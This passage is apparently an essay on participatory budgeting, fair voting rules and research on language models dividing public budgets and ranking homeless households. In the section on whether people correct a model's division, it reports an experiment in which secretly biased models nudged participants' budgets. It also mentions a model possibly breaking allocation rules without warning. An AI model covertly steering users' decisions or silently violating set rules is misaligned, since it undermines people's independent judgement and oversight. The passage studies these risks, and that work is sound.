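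Researchers disagree about whether the votes changed what the city bought. Calabrese, Williams and Gupta, in *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?*, found that participating districts funded more projects, which were smaller on average, but did not move money between purposes, such as from parks to health. Carolin Hagelskamp and David Schleifer, writing for bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, reported shifts towards schools, public housing and streets. Even if Hagelskamp and Schleifer are right, the extra money for schools could go to those in well-off neighbourhoods.

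Winning a vote may not solve the problem that led people to ask for money, either. *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools* (Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina, 2021) found that New York schools that won votes received more capital funding, but found no evidence that the schools improved as a result.

### A randomised test in Indonesia

Cities choose their own voting systems, so the effect of a system is usually hard to separate from the politics that produced it. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 49 Indonesian villages to one of two ways of choosing projects. Each village proposed two projects, a general one and one chosen by women, to a national programme that paid for roads, water supplies and other small works.

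In 32 villages, representatives chose projects at meetings, as the programme normally required. In the other 17, every adult could vote directly on the list of projects in a plebiscite. About 48 people attended a typical meeting, many of them officials or neighbourhood heads. The plebiscites drew 807 voters on average, or 79% of those eligible.

This large increase in participation barely changed which general project the villages chose. Roads and bridges won about 60% of the time under both systems. More of the women's projects went to poorer hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village. But the types of project moved closer to what village leaders preferred, though the evidence for this is weaker.

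Olken attributes this to how projects got onto the list, which the vote did not change. In both groups of villages, small meetings in each hamlet chose the options, and leaders may have dominated those meetings in poor hamlets. Poor women could then vote for a project near their homes, but not necessarily for the kind of project they most wanted. In the survey, 35% of the poorest quarter of households most wanted irrigation and 33% a road, compared with 11% and 63% of the richest quarter.

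Villagers were much happier with the plebiscites. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, and more people said they would contribute labour. The increase in satisfaction remained after Olken accounted for the type of project and whether it was in the respondent's hamlet, so people seem to have valued the vote itself. This is a good reason to hold a vote, but it also means a city can't use satisfaction surveys to show that money reached those in greatest need.

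The experiment compared two forms of participation, so it does not show what would have happened if officials had chosen alone. With only 49 villages, it could also have missed modest changes in the projects.

### Who takes part?

Turnout varies greatly and is usually much lower than in Olken's plebiscites. The figures for Aarau, a small Swiss city, come from *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025).

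| Process | People taking part | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre assemblies, around 2000 | More than 20,000 a year | 2% of residents |
| Indonesian village meetings | 48 on average | 2% of residents |
| Aarau vote, 2023 | 1,703 | 12% of eligible voters |
| Indonesian plebiscites | 807 on average | 79% of eligible voters |

Poorer residents can be well represented even when turnout is low. Gonçalves cites a 2002 survey in Porto Alegre, which found that people at the assemblies had lower incomes than the average resident and were more often women, retired or unskilled workers. In the United States, according to PublicCEO, surveys by the research group Public Agenda found that lower-income residents were at least proportionately represented among voters in most communities. bpb reports that voter surveys in New York suggest the process attracted many young people, people of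 colour and people who belonged to no community organisation.

But these figures don't show whether the neediest people took part. A retired worker with a low income may have time for a three-hour assembly that a single parent working nights can't attend. Voting takes less time, perhaps ten minutes in Olken's villages, so it should exclude fewer people. In Porto Alegre, those who went on to join the participatory council tended to have more education or income than the average resident. Poor residents could therefore fill the assemblies and still have less influence over the detailed criteria.

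### Small budgets that politicians can withdraw

Residents often decide how to spend very little money. Aarau's vote covered 50,000 Swiss francs, about 3.50 francs for each eligible voter. Grenoble in France spent €4 million on 38 projects between 2015 and 2019, according to Providus' *Frequently asked questions about participatory budgeting in municipalities*. In the United States, about 93,600 people decided how to spend $49.5 million in 2015–16, as Hagelskamp, Schleifer and colleagues report. This paid for 264 projects, averaging about $190,000 each, which is enough to repair a playground but not to house the homeless families who live near it.

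A small vote can also distract from a much larger decision. Suppose a city lets residents allocate €1 million and changes its formula for the other €99 million so that poor districts get 3% less. If those districts were receiving half of the €99 million, they would lose about €1.5 million, more than they could regain even by winning the entire vote budget.

Politicians can also end participatory budgeting. In Brazil, a mayor can adopt or abandon it without the legislature's approval, and after each electoral term that Gonçalves studied, some cities dropped it. Between 2001 and 2004, 169 municipalities with 27% of the country's population used it, but its use has since declined. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* proposes that new laws left mayors with less freedom over their budgets, and so less money to offer residents.

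A programme's quality depends on the politician who sponsors it. Shybalkina, in *Public participation in budgeting can have benefits*, compared six New York districts and found that council members' incentives strongly affected how much their districts invested in the process. This is a serious weakness if the poorest areas need the most outreach. Touchton and Wampler found the largest effects in long-running programmes, but a new mayor can end a programme before it has run that long.

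### How the counting rule changes the winners

Most cities fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. Under this rule, a group that is only slightly larger than another can take the whole budget.

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100. Six live in the north and approve two projects that cost 50 each. Four live in the south and approve one project that costs 40. Each northern project has six votes and the southern one has four, so the city buys both northern projects and the south gets nothing.

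Computer scientists designed the Method of Equal Shares to prevent this. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* sets out the steps:

1. Divide the budget equally among the people who voted. Here, each voter gets 10.
2. Rule out any project whose supporters can't afford it with their combined shares.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most support, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
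4. Count the support for the other projects again. Voters with nothing left no longer count, and those who can't afford an equal part of the cost count as a fraction of a vote.
5. Repeat until no group of supporters can afford another project.

One northern project wins first. Its six supporters pay 8.33 each, which leaves them 10 in total, too little to buy the second northern project. The four southern voters have 40, exactly the price of their project. Each area gets one project, and 10 remains unspent.

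Cities usually try to spend leftover money by repeating the calculation with larger hypothetical shares, as long as the winning projects still fit the real budget. That does not help here because if each share rose to 16.67, the northern voters could afford their second project, but the three projects together would cost 140, exceeding the budget.

#### Non-voters get no share

The method protects groups of voters rather than groups of residents. If two of the four southern voters stay at home, each of the remaining eight voters starts with 12.50, and the two southerners can't afford their project with their combined 25. As the city raises the shares to use up the budget, the northern voters can buy their second project when each share reaches 16.67, but the southerners would need 20 each to buy theirs, so the north again gets everything.

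The two people who stayed at home may have needed the southern project more than anyone. They would have benefited if enough of their neighbours had voted for it, but the method gave them no share of their own. The method also gives rich and poor voters equal shares.

#### Results in real cities

In April 2023, the Polish town of Wieliczka became the first to use the method, for a budget of 1 million zloty. The results page, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), reports that 18% of the 6,586 voters got none of the projects they had supported. Under the usual rule, 28% would have got none, and the southern part of the municipality would have had no projects. The method's designers helped produce this analysis, but anyone with the ballots can repeat the count.

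Aarau used the method later that year. Voters could spread ten points over at least three of 33 projects. Seventeen projects won, compared with seven under the usual rule. Five districts got more projects and none got fewer. Every district received some of the money, according to *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023). Pournaras and colleagues, who had helped the city design the process, found in surveys that Aarau's voters preferred the method and thought it fairer. Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have since used it too.

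Researchers have also used the method to recount past votes. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) applied it to 35 Amsterdam votes and found that it did better on every measure of fairness studied, with a small loss in total voter satisfaction. *Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues, 2023) found that it would have made results considerably fairer. These recounts assume that people would have proposed the same projects under a different rule, which may be wrong. In Aarau, residents knew the rule in advance, and their proposals took up a smaller part of the budget than usual.

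The method's main drawback is that popular, expensive projects can lose. A third of Aarau's voters supported a "wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project, but it would have used 40% of the budget and did not win. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) finds that the method often rejects projects among the four most popular. This could work against a poor district that needs one large sewer rather than ten flower beds.

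In these comparisons, a result is fair if the winning projects match the votes or if the city spreads them more evenly. Neither measure shows whether the projects went to the people in greatest need. For example, a project at the edge of a city may be in its poorest area or its most expensive suburb.

### Where AI fits in

Pournaras reviews research on using AI to advise residents on how to vote, or to vote for people who would otherwise abstain. The AI systems showed biases and inconsistencies, but these affected the results less when the city used Equal Shares and a ballot that let voters express more than a single choice. This is likely because the usual rule spends much of the budget on a few large projects, so a small error in the votes can change where most of the money goes.

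Having an AI vote for absent people seems to address the method's main weakness, but only if it predicts their choices correctly. In the ten-voter example, adding the two missing southern votes would win back the southern project. If the AI assumed the absent pair agreed with most voters, there would be eight northern votes and two southern ones, and the north would get everything. Developers can test the model on people who voted, but its predictions are hardest to check for the absent people it is supposed to help, because they may want different things.

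Software that sorts proposals can also change the winners before anyone votes. In Olken's villages, human facilitators combined similar ideas so that the ballot did not list them twice. A language model could do this for thousands of proposals. If it mistakenly lists the same southern project twice, and two of the four southern voters choose each entry, each entry has supporters with a combined share of 20 and a cost of 40, so neither wins. Merging proposals that should stay separate is as serious a mistake. If the model merges a request for a wheelchair ramp at a clinic into a general plan to renovate the building, the plan could win but leave out the ramp.

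Summaries of public comments can also leave out urgent needs. If 190 residents comment on parks and ten report that they can't get into the clinic, an accurate summary of the main themes might mention only parks. Officials should ask for rare and serious problems to be listed separately, and let the people who raised them check the result.

A model that predicts votes could help a city avoid preparing detailed plans for projects with no chance of winning. But if officials use its predictions to decide what goes on the ballot, a small group never gets the chance to persuade its neighbours. Porto Alegre's assemblies gave residents that chance, because people heard what other areas lacked before the city settled its priorities.

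### What votes reveal about need

Proposals and votes record felt and expressed need, often in more detail than any formula does. Residents know which street floods and which bus stop feels unsafe at night. In Brazil, residents also asked for the kind of spending that probably saved children's lives.

Voting works much less well for comparing how serious different needs are. Two hundred people who would like a better playground can outvote ten families without running water. Letting people distribute points helps only a little, because someone who cares strongly about wild bees can give them as many points as another person gives to clean water. People also can't vote for help with a danger they don't know about, such as lead in their pipes.

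A city can first divide the money between areas using a needs-based formula, then let residents vote on projects within each area. In the ten-voter example, if the formula reserved 40 for the south, two southern voters would be enough to choose the southern project, and their neighbours who did not vote would benefit too. The city would still need surveys or home visits to find people who neither vote nor appear in its records. It could start with the poor districts where turnout was lowest.

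## How do language models divide a budget?

If an official asks a language model to divide a budget without saying what the division should achieve, the model will still return figures that serve some aims better than others. This is called a default division. Nobody chose its objective, which comes from the model's training and the wording of the request. In experiments, default divisions have differed between tasks, and sometimes between two runs of the same task.

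### Social budgets for Spain and Germany

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Each model produced six budgets per country. The prompt told the model that it was a public policy expert, gave the total budget ($390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany) and described the country's main problems. The model had to split the money among 72 budget lines in 12 areas and justify each line in a sentence or two.

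The researchers compared the results with the approximate pattern of actual social spending in Europe. The last column below shows what each area would get if every budget line received the same amount.

| Area | Actual spending | Average of the four models | Even split across 72 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Family and children | 8–10% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
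| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8.7% | 9.7% |

The model averages for pensions and housing are for Spain. For Germany they were 14.1% and 8.2%.

The averages hide large differences between models and between runs. Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6% and GPT-4o gave them 7.9%, a gap of about $69 billion a year. Claude's six Spanish budgets all put pensions between 24% and 26%, but DeepSeek's share for Spanish health ranged from 7% to 24% under identical instructions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each proposed almost the same division for Spain and Germany, although the prompts described different problems. Only Claude changed its priorities much, putting pensions first in Spain and health first in Germany.

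#### Is actual spending the right comparison?

Spain's actual budget is not necessarily just, and someone who thinks it does too much for pensioners and too little for young people who can't afford a home might prefer the models' budget. But much of the pension money pays for benefits that people have earned through past contributions. If pensions took 40% of Spain's budget, they would cost $156 billion, and the models' average allocation would reduce that to about $60 billion. No government could make that change in a year without breaking its promises to pensioners.

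The comparison also makes the gap look larger than it is. The models' list included education, justice and the environment, which the figures for actual social spending mostly leave out, so any money for these areas reduced the share left for pensions. Roughly 40% of the models' money went to the seven areas missing from the table. Counting only the five areas in the table, pensions received about 26% of the models' money and 49% of actual spending, so the models still gave pensions only about half their real share.

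Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions. The prompt may have contributed, because it mentioned housing problems in both countries and youth unemployment in Spain. But it also mentioned ageing in both, and pensions still fell far short.

The layout of the list could also explain part of the result. Housing had seven budget lines and pensions had five, so a model that spread money fairly evenly across the lines would give housing more. GPT-4o's 7.9% for pensions is close to the 6.9% that an even split would produce. If the layout does affect the result, a ministry could raise the pension budget just by breaking pensions into ten lines. Researchers could test this by regrouping the list and removing the description of problems.

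The study's significance tests are unreliable. With 24 budgets per country, the statistic it uses cannot exceed 23, but the reported value for justice in Spain is 49.5. The researchers probably counted each budget line as a separate observation, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The gap between Claude and GPT-4o on Spanish pensions is large enough to be convincing without the tests. Stronger models have since replaced the four in the study and may divide the money differently.

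### Productivity and equality in a simulated town

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on how 20 models trade productivity against equality. Each model acted as the "mayor of a small town" and assigned maths problems and research questions to 12 members, which were smaller language models of varying ability. Members earned a commission for every task they received, whether or not they solved it, so the tasks represented paid work. The mayor saw each member's test scores at the start and a running record of results after that.

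The researchers measured productivity as return, the number of correct answers divided by the cost of the computing. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which compares the amounts that every pair of recipients receives:

Gini = (sum of the differences between all pairs, counting each pair twice) ÷ (2 × number of recipients² × average amount)

Equal shares give a Gini of 0, and a value close to 1 means that one recipient has almost everything. If four workers get 40, 30, 20 and 10 tasks, the differences between pairs add up to 100, or 200 when each pair is counted twice. The Gini is 200 ÷ (2 × 16 × 25), or 0.25, where 16 is the number of workers squared and 25 is the mean number of tasks.

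The benchmark reports equality as 1 minus the Gini and multiplies it by return to get an overall score. The researchers also tested simple rules that need no language model. These are some of the results:

| Allocator | Equality | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Choose a member at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
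| Choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Choose among those with the highest return | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

An equality of 0.415 is about what the town would have if five members shared all the work equally and the other seven got none. Every model distributed work less equally than random choice did.

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour productivity at the expense of severe inequality. The inequality is clear, but the models were also not very productive. The highest return from any model was 69.5, compared with 122.2 for the simple rule aimed at return. GPT-5-High's return was only 14% higher than that of the fewest-tasks rule, with less than half the equality. Both simple rules with a single aim outscored all 20 models, and random choice outscored 15 of them.

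Some of the inequality may have come from the models' reliance on reputation. The researchers found that GPT-5-High and several other leading models relied heavily on members' initial test scores, even when those members later produced only moderate returns. A model dividing grants could make the same mistake by favouring councils with good reputations.

#### How wording and length changed the result

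The prompt already told the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", without saying how much of one to give up for the other. The researchers added pressure to the prompts of ten models. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average, which is like giving one more of the 12 members a full share of the work. Offering a reward for equality raised it by the same average amount. The threat reduced average return by 6.3 points, and the reward reduced it by 7.3. Gentler appeals to fairness raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03.

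When Shi and colleagues limited the models' explanations to one sentence, eight of nine models distributed work less equally. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards productivity, but return rose in only five of the nine. A department that limits answer length to save money could therefore change who gets funded without realising it.

#### Is the town like a public budget?

Nobody in the town is ill, homeless or otherwise in need, and equality means giving everyone the same number of tasks, which is not the aim of a needs-based budget. Return also depends on the recipient's ability, so the mayor's job is more like awarding contracts than dividing money between clinics. The benchmark is good evidence that models make trade-offs nobody specified, but much weaker evidence of how they would treat a poor district.

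### Different defaults for patients

*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 medical dilemmas in which doctors could defend either of two options. All the models tended to put justice ahead of the patient's benefit, the patient's own wishes and the avoidance of harm. They mostly treated justice as equal distribution and gave little extra priority to patients in greater need.

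The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. They favoured justice when a committee decided, the patient's benefit when a medical team did, and the patient's wishes when an individual did. The decision-maker was part of each case, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the pattern. If the effect is real, a health ministry could get different advice by describing itself as a committee.

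*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models on the choice between two patients who need the same kidney. One patient's drinking, drug use, smoking or diet may have contributed to the illness. People and models gave almost the same ratings of how responsible that patient was for the behaviour, averaging 4.42 and 4.43 respectively on a five-point scale. Most people then gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models usually chose to decide at random. Letting the models reason for longer did not bring their choices closer to people's.

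A lottery is a defensible way to choose between patients with equal needs, and it may be better than the majority's preference. But a hospital that adopted the model's answer without discussion would be taking a side in an old moral dispute without meaning to.

Newer models don't necessarily judge fairness more like people do. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who imagined themselves as one of four pirates dividing treasure. Each judged whether their share was acceptable or whether to swap it. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, matched people's answers 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4-14B matched 67%. Three models' written reasoning focused on their own gain when the question offered a swap and they could see every share, but more often used a standard of fairness when the question asked whether the share was acceptable.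 The exercise leaves out need, so it can't show whether newer models would divide a public budget better.

### Ranking homeless households

The closest test to a real allocation used the records of homeless people in St. Louis, Missouri. The city has too little housing for everyone who asks, and federal policy requires local services to consider how vulnerable each household is. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested whether language models could put these households in order of priority:

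1. They gave a model two households' answers to an official questionnaire, covering matters such as health and how long they had been without stable housing.
2. The model chose which household should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term place with support. The other would get an emergency shelter.
3. They repeated this for about 40% of all possible pairs and combined the choices into one ranking.
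4. They ran the whole process again and compared the two rankings.

The table gives the correlation between the two runs. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

| Group | Households | Llama model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A young person near the top of DeepSeek's first list could therefore be almost anywhere on its second. The rankings also barely correlated with the city's main vulnerability score (−0.20 to 0.22). That score is a weak standard, since critics have found it biased and too simple. It predicted only moderately well which single adults received intensive housing support, and hardly better than chance for families and young people.

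These results probably understate what current models can do. The records were confidential, so the researchers used only small models that could run on their own computers. Some of the instability may also have come from comparing different pairs in each run.

A separate test used larger models and ten public pairs of households. When given only a prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models tended to give the intensive support to the lower-risk household. A city might defend this choice if it wanted to house people who were likely to stay housed, but it conflicts with a policy of helping the most vulnerable first. The prompt did not specify either aim. Ordinary people who took the same test also split between the two.

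#### Can a stable ranking still be unreliable?

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within a single run. Suppose a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No ranking can match all three choices, so the software that combines them has to override one, and a household's place may depend on which. If the model decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all groups of three households would contain such a cycle.

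The researchers found that the rate of circles stayed roughly constant as the list grew, both for the St. Louis households and for emergency patients in a hospital dataset. If the models contradicted themselves only when households were nearly equal, circles should have become rarer, because more of the comparisons would have involved clear differences. The models were again small.

Consistency within a run also did not guarantee the same ranking in the next run. Of the three models tested, Llama contradicted itself least on all four datasets. Qwen contradicted itself most on three of them, but its rankings were the most similar from one run to the next. Adding more comparisons made the rankings steadier without improving the individual judgements. A city would need to check for both contradictions within a run and changes between runs, and neither check would detect a model that consistently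 put the wrong families first.

### Do people correct the model's division?

A human who makes the final decision can reject a model's proposal, but may also adopt its priorities. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money among four services. Participants first divided the money themselves, then discussed their choices with the language model GPT-3.5 and made a final division. The researchers had secretly instructed some copies of the model to favour liberal or conservative priorities.

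People moved towards the model's politics even when they held opposing views. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with a conservative model | Republicans with a liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Compared with people who used a neutral model, Democrats made statistically significant shifts in funding for education and veterans, and Republicans did so for education and public safety. The Democrats' shift, after an average of about five messages, would take $5.7 million from education in a $100 million budget.

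Recognising the bias did not seem to protect people from it. About 54% of those who used a biased model noticed the bias, and their budgets moved about as much as the budgets of those who didn't, though the sample may have been too small to detect a modest difference. The biased models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as citizens' safety or a more equal society. Each point could sound reasonable, so a mayor might not notice what the model had left out.

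The researchers made these models biased on purpose, and the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. A finance official who knows the budget well might be harder to influence, and a model's default division may be less slanted. But almost half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, and a busy official might do the same. If the official's final figures then resemble the model's, the official's approval is weak evidence of independent judgement.

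### Would clear instructions solve the problem?

A supporter of these systems could reply that the researchers got arbitrary answers because they asked vague questions. An official who wants the worst-off districts to come first can tell the model so, and newer models may follow instructions more reliably than those in the older experiments. This reply has some merit. None of these experiments tested whether a model could correctly apply a complete formula, so they are not evidence that models would fail at it.

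But instructions override a model's defaults only for the choices they cover. "Fairly and efficiently" left the mayor's main trade-off open, just as "according to need" leaves open which rule to apply. The staff who used ChatGPT to review humanities grants also did not define their central term. Even an instruction to put the worst-off district first does not specify which index measures hardship, how much to hold back for emergencies or whether any district may lose its whole grant, so the model will fill in those choices itself.

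If officials settle all of this, they have written a formula or an objective for an optimiser. Ordinary software can then calculate the division exactly, with the same result every time. A language model could write that software, but it would no longer need to choose the figures itself. In the simulated town, a one-sentence rule that gave the next task to whoever had received the fewest so far achieved far more equality than any model.

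Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose giving models real spending data, or training them on it, to correct the budgets they produce. This would probably raise the share for pensions. It would also make past spending the objective, which is circular in the same way as England's council formula.

Ministries also use defaults. One that repeats last year's budget with 2% added may be following priorities that no current minister chose. But people can look up last year's figures, and the services that depend on them have had time to plan, neither of which is true of a new default from a language model.

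Officials can still use a model to find choices they have overlooked. They could ask for several ways to divide the budget, each with a different stated objective, and see which districts gain or lose. They could also repeat one request many times, reorder or regroup the budget lines, and change the description of who is deciding. If the figures change while the facts and the objective stay the same, the officials still have a choice to make.

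## Who should set the objective, and who may overrule the result?

Somebody has to choose an allocator's objective, and somebody needs the power to override a result that is wrong or intolerable. Elected politicians usually hold both powers in law, but they leave much of the work to officials, expert committees and software suppliers. Nevada's at-risk funding, for example, depends on choices by legislators, the State Board and a private company.

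### What gives someone the right to decide?

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what people use their power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. A model that estimates need accurately helps only with the first question.

Some philosophers think good results are enough to justify an allocator's authority. If a model would save more lives than a minister, sick people may not care who authorised it. Lazar disagrees, arguing that people are not the equals of rulers they can't control, even if those rulers govern wisely. Good results also can't show that the right person chose the standard for judging a budget. The five rules for dividing money among districts A, B and C each look best by their own standard, yet they gave C anything from €50 to €900 per head.

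*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly argues that a social media service does not gain authority over its users by being useful. In its account, legitimacy depends on whether the public recognises a power as justified. Public acceptance matters, but it can mislead. In Olken's study of Indonesian villages, a direct vote pleased villagers but barely changed which general projects they got.

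#### Authorisation

Lazar thinks the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which the public can withdraw. The authorisation also has to be public. Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to choose 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a resident to pick up litter, the resident can't tell whether the order has any authority. A council that loses money because of a model is in a similar position if it can't find out whether legislators approved the model, or for what purpose.

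Legislators can authorise an allocation in terms too vague to mean much, as when a law tells a ministry only to divide money "according to need". They can also authorise something unfair, as when Ghana's parliament voted for formulas that favoured closely contested districts.

#### Fair procedure and public reasons

Procedure limits what authorised people may do. Lazar would require them to stay within a defined area, follow clear rules that everyone knows in advance, and treat like cases alike. People who lose out from a decision should be able to see the reasons and evidence and challenge them. Lazar thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, so they need not explain every grant separately. But any reasonably competent citizen should be able to check that the system is legitimate.

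The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a procedure for health insurers and health services, which have to refuse some treatments even though people disagree about the principles. They called it "accountability for reasonableness", and it has four conditions:

- The body publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited money.
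- People can appeal, and the body can revise its decisions when new evidence appears.
- Someone enforces the first three conditions.

The demand for relevant reasons resembles John Rawls's idea of public reason, which *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) discusses in relation to automated decisions. Public reasons rely on common sense, shared political values and uncontroversial science, not on one group's religion or philosophy. A minister can defend giving rural areas extra weight by citing the cost of long journeys, but not the party's prospects in rural seats. A secret score is a poor public reason because outsiders can't tell whether the science behind it is controversial.

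In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply this approach to AI. They argue that developers must be able to justify a system to the people it affects, who hold different moral beliefs, and that it isn't enough to show that the system follows its user's intentions or is helpful, honest and harmless. They would therefore align AI with principles chosen through a fair process. This builds on *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), which looks for principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their disagreements, instead of trying to find the true ones.

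These accounts are more useful for excluding bad reasons than for choosing between good ones. Fair-minded people can still disagree about which rule to use, so a fair process has to end in a decision by someone with authority. Results matter too, and Gabriel argues elsewhere that AI systems used where norms of equal justice apply must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. A sensible arrangement is for elected bodies to authorise the objective, for procedure and public reasons to govern its use, and for results to show whether it should continue.

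### Hidden choices and neglected minorities

Critics often object that expert committees present moral choices as technical ones. England's formula for GP funding shows how easily this can happen. According to NHS England, the Advisory Committee on Resource Allocation left rural location out of its workload estimates because it could not tell whether the pattern in the data reflected extra work or different habits among rural practices. This caution is statistically reasonable, but it has the same effect on the budget as deciding that rural practices need nothing extra.

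Legislators can't solve this by setting hundreds of statistical weights themselves, but they can identify the value choices by asking whether two people who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about an item. An elected body should make those choices. When the facts are unknown, the committee can publish two or three defensible versions, show how much every area would receive under each, and let the elected body choose. The committee already does something like this when it calls the share reserved for unmet need a policy decision.

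Elected bodies face the opposite objection, that majorities neglect minorities. Suppose districts A, B and C have equal populations and their residents vote on two plans. One gives each district a third of the money, and the other gives half each to A and B and nothing to C. If everyone votes for the plan that gives their own district more, the second plan wins by two to one, even if C is the neediest.

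One reply is that people don't vote only for their own gain. Another is that legislators can guarantee a minimum before anyone knows who will rely on it. The same idea underlies Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes how people could choose principles for AI this way. Someone who might turn out to live in C has a strong reason to reject a plan that gives C nothing.

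Protections that are hard to change can also stop a majority from correcting a bad rule. Nevada's one-fifth limit is in state law, so the State Board can't raise it even if the evidence shows that more pupils need help. Taking decisions away from voters doesn't guarantee that minorities do better, either. The hospital algorithm kept many sick Black patients out of a programme, and nobody had voted for it.

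### What must be written down?

People can authorise an objective only if they know what it is, so it should be written down before anyone runs the allocator. This written specification should settle at least six things. The examples here are for an imaginary grant to help disabled and older adults at home.

| Item | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population served | Who counts, and when? | Every adult living in the district on 1 July |
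| Meaning of need | What should the measure capture? | Hours of help needed to wash, dress and eat, whether or not anyone provides them |
| Rule of division | How does need become money? | In proportion to those hours, adjusted for local wages |
| Guaranteed minimum | What does each district get regardless? | At least 70% of the average grant per adult |
| Limit on yearly change | How fast can a grant fall? | By no more than 3% a year |
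| Treatment of uncertainty | What happens when estimates are weak? | Move them part of the way towards the national average |

General principles can't replace these entries. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* points out that a list of agreed values does not show when a system has upheld one, or what it should do when two conflict. A principle such as "protect vulnerable districts" could support a guaranteed minimum, a limit on losses, or neither.

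Precise entries can also conflict. If the government cuts the total by 5%, it can't keep a promise that no district will lose more than 3%. An optimiser would report that no solution exists, while a language model might break one of the rules without any warning. The specification therefore needs an order of priority. In this case, it could require every grant to fall by the same percentage when the total falls by more than 3%.

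If the allocator uses a prediction, the specification should also state the target variable next to the definition of need, so that readers can compare them. For example, if need is defined as "hours of help needed" and the model predicts "hours of help paid for last year", readers could see that the model misses people who get no help.

### Can an allocator learn its objective from votes?

An AI system could instead learn what people prefer, so people would have to specify less of the objective themselves. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this at the AI company DeepMind, in which the researchers trained an allocator to win votes.

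Groups of four people played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund then grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players.

Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three standard ones. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poor players each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

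| Rule | Basis for payment | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, people can benefit without contributing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule leaves the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so that player would end up with more by keeping them.

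The researchers trained their allocator in four steps:

1. They recorded how people played, then trained neural networks to imitate their play and their votes.
2. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, searched for the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players.
3. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.
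4. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

The resulting rule paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It won a majority against every rival:

| Rival | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
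| AI trained on simulated players who only maximised their own return | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 63.3% |

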